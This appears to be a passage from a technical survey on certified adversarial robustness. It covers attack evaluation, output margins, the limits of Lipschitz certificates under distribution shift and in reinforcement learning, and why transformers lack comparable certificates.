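For the scores 4.0, 3.1 and −2.0, with the first belonging to the correct class, the difference of logits ratio loss is −0.15, and multiplying all three scores by 10 does not change it. AutoAttack combines a version of this loss aimed at specific classes with an attack on cross-entropy, a search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Across 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than reported for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

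#### Logit pairing

Logit pairing was another early attempt to make classifiers robust through their scores. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the network's scores for an image and for its perturbed copy. The paper reported the best accuracy under attack at the time. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) then attacked a network trained this way, perturbing each image to push the network toward a chosen wrong class. The network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly.

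Two simpler versions did not use adversarial training. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), clean logit pairing pulled together the scores of unrelated images, often from different classes, and logit squeezing penalized large scores. Both seemed to improve robustness, which surprised the inventors. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) suggests in its title a less favorable explanation, that the methods may have fooled the attacks. Squeezing the scores reduces the output margin, so these apparent gains cannot have come from larger margins.

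#### What larger margins can still achieve

Kanai and colleagues showed that enlarging output margins can help even without a Lipschitz bound. They kept cross-entropy for most inputs but gave the 40% with the smallest margins a one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = log(1 + e^(−f_y)) + Σ log(1 + e^(f_j)), with j ranging over every class except y.

In a simplified model where training can move the scores freely, this loss eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does. Larger margins alone don't show greater robustness, since multiplying the scores by two also doubles the margins, but the researchers also found that fewer inputs had a margin too small for their local gradient. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4%. Using the new loss on every input enlarged the training margins further but widened the gap between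 training and test accuracy, so robustness on new images fell.

Adversarial training without certificates also achieves much higher measured robustness than methods that provide them. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network that keeps about 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. A better attack can lower such figures, but it cannot reduce accuracy below a minimum proven by a sound certificate. When Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, its reported accuracy under attack fell from 96.4% to 94.0%, still above its proven minimum of 93.3%.

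### Stable decisions that are wrong

A certificate shows that the decision will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. On CIFAR-10, about 22% of the predictions certified by Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier were wrong, compared with about 0.4% on MNIST, where the network was much more accurate.

Certified CIFAR-10 predictions were still correct more often than the others (about 78% compared with 40%). A system that acts only on certified predictions would make fewer mistakes, but it would reject more than half of the images and still be wrong on more than a fifth of the rest.

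An attacker can also search for images that a classifier mislabels but certifies with a large radius. Ghiasi and colleagues did this in 2020 to several kinds of certified classifier. They changed images by more than the certified radius, keeping them natural-looking, so that a wrong class won by a wide margin. The certificates were mathematically valid because nearby images got the same wrong label.

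The certified regions around two inputs with different decisions cannot overlap, so turning an image with a certified radius of 0.24 into one with a different label and the same radius takes an l2 change of at least 0.48. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.48 shifts each 8-bit color value by only a little over two steps. The change actually needed may be larger, but this minimum is so small that a certificate of this size does little to rule out a deliberately altered image.

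Policies trained by imitation have the same weakness. The student in SortRL learns a large margin for whichever action its teacher chose. If the teacher brakes too late in some situation, a successful student will too, even when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Enlarging the margin cannot correct the teacher's mistake, so the teacher's decisions need a separate check before training. Classifiers similarly need a check for mislabeled training images and a test of whether the network recognizes when inputs are unlike its training data.

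### Where distance and meaning differ

Certificates treat all perturbations of the same norm alike, although people do not. If a 32-by-32 color image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes 96 color values from one extreme to the other, an l2 distance of 9.8. This is about 70 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, yet people would still say that the image shows the same thing. A four-degree rotation also moves the pixels at the edge of such an image by about one pixel.

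Even a uniform change in brightness can be too large for an l2 certificate. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes it by 2.8 in the l2 norm, about 20 times the usual radius. The same change is 0.05 in the l-infinity norm, so an l-infinity certificate might cover it. Neither norm handles shifts and rotations well, because these can change individual pixels by almost the full range.

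A classifier can also err by keeping its decision when a small perturbation changes the correct answer. With an l-infinity perturbation of size 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform gray, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint. No classifier could sensibly keep its original decision on every image perturbed this much.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the correct label in the judgment of human viewers. Networks certified as robust to changes of that size kept their original answers and were therefore wrong. They called these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples and found that defenses against ordinary adversarial examples can make networks more vulnerable to them.

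A larger radius covers more harmless changes but also more changes that ought to alter the decision. Such decision-altering changes are probably rare at the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, because the perturbation cannot change any color value by more than 0.14. The risk is greater for large l-infinity radii on simple images such as handwritten digits, where a faint stroke can turn one digit into another.

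The choice of units can create the same mismatch for a control policy. The standard CartPole task ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 meters from the center. With unscaled readings, an l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 allows a position error of 10 centimeters, which is 4% of the permitted distance, and an angle error of 5.7 degrees, which is almost half of the permitted tilt. A controller that ignored such a difference in angle would let the pole fall. Dividing each reading by its sensor's expected error before measuring distances would make the radius more meaningful.

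The Lipschitz argument also works with distances other than norms. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text that measures distance by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions, so its certified radius is a number of edits. This suits text better than a distance between lists of numbers, although one edit can still reverse the meaning of a sentence. Training on rotated and shifted images can help a classifier handle these harmless changes, but it does not extend the certificate to them.

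### New data and changed environments

Certificates from a global Lipschitz constant remain valid on unfamiliar data, but the certified robust accuracy (CRA) measured on a test set is not guaranteed to hold there. New inputs may have smaller margins, and more of the decisions may be wrong.

In a network that has only linear layers and ReLUs, with no bias terms, halving every pixel value in an image, as poor light might, also halves every score. The decision stays the same, but the margin and the certified radius fall by half. The darkened image is therefore certified at a radius of 0.14 only if the original had a certified radius of at least 0.28. As a result, the share of certified predictions can drop sharply even though accuracy does not change.

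Moving an input by a distance d reduces its certified radius by at most d, so certificates degrade gradually under small shifts. For example, an image with a radius of 0.24 keeps a radius of at least 0.14 after a change of size 0.10. But most changes in lighting, camera or location are much larger than that.

An operator can monitor margins during deployment, because computing them requires no labels. A general decline suggests that the inputs have changed and that the test results may no longer apply. Stable margins do not rule out a problem, because the network may be confidently wrong on the new data. The operator needs a fresh sample of labeled inputs to check whether CRA has fallen.

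#### Perturbations a policy did not train for

Ezgi Korkmaz has studied this problem in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues cite the finding that adversarially trained policies may remain sensitive to policy-independent perturbations, which an attacker can choose without using the policy's gradients. Examples include changes in brightness and contrast, blur, and small rotations. In a 2023 paper, Korkmaz reported that ordinarily trained policies could be more robust to such changes than policies from leading adversarial training methods.

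This is good evidence against treating robustness to one attack as robustness in general. It is weaker evidence about policies such as SortRL's, because the experiments tested adversarial training, not networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. An l-infinity certificate at 5/255 covers a uniform brightness change of that size, whether or not an attacker causes it, but not a rotation that moves a bright object onto a dark background. Testing certified policies on both kinds of change would show how much of Korkmaz's result applies to them.

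#### Changed dynamics and failed actions

Nie and colleagues list altered actions, uncertain dynamics, changed domains and altered rewards as problems separate from altered observations. An action margin only affects which action the policy selects, so it cannot help if a motor then carries out a different one. If the motor does this on 1% of steps, a 1,000-step episode contains ten wrong actions on average, even if every decision has a certificate.

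Changed dynamics can make the selected action a bad choice. Suppose a robot learned to brake two meters before an obstacle, but now carries a load that doubles its stopping distance. Even with accurate sensors and a large margin, it hits the obstacle. The robot may also drift into states that were rare or absent in training, so training has not encouraged large margins there.

A Lipschitz limit can still help indirectly. The pendulum policy of Barbara and colleagues tolerated a measurement delay that made a policy without the limit fail, probably because a smoother controller reacts less abruptly to outdated readings. This was an experimental result for one task, and it did not follow from the observation certificate. Designers who expect changes in the dynamics need to train and test policies under those changes, for example by varying mass, friction and delay.

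### Why transformers lack comparable certificates

Transformers represent an input as a sequence of tokens, such as image patches or pieces of text. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

If attention has no learned weights and the tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, the output for the first token is 0. Its dot products with all three tokens are 0, so the output is their plain average. Changing the first token to 0.1 makes the dot products 0.01, 1 and −1. The softmax then gives the second token the most weight, and the output rises to 5.8, 58 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, changing the first token by 0.01 moves the output by 57.5, or 5,750 times as much. Larger tokens can raise this factor without limit.

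Images have bounded pixel values, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on the set of possible images. However, this constant depends on how large the tokens can become inside the network, and multiplying these bounds over many layers probably gives a radius too small to be useful.

Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, adds to the difficulty. It subtracts the average of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (0.01, −0.01) becomes (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) becomes (−1, 1). This multiplies the distance between the two tokens by 100, and the factor grows as the values within each token get closer together.

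The modified forms of attention that do have a Lipschitz constant have their own difficulties. Brau and colleagues note that the bound for distance-based attention worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, which uses a bounded similarity, also has to replace layer normalization with simple centering and weight the residual connections. Designers have used these changes mainly to stabilize training, not to issue certificates.

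As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with comparable certificates, and the year's progress has come from architectures that avoid attention, such as LipNeXt. These work well for image classification but don't directly help someone who has to certify an existing transformer. For that, randomized smoothing is the most practical option because it works with any network, although it requires many samples and has a small chance of error.
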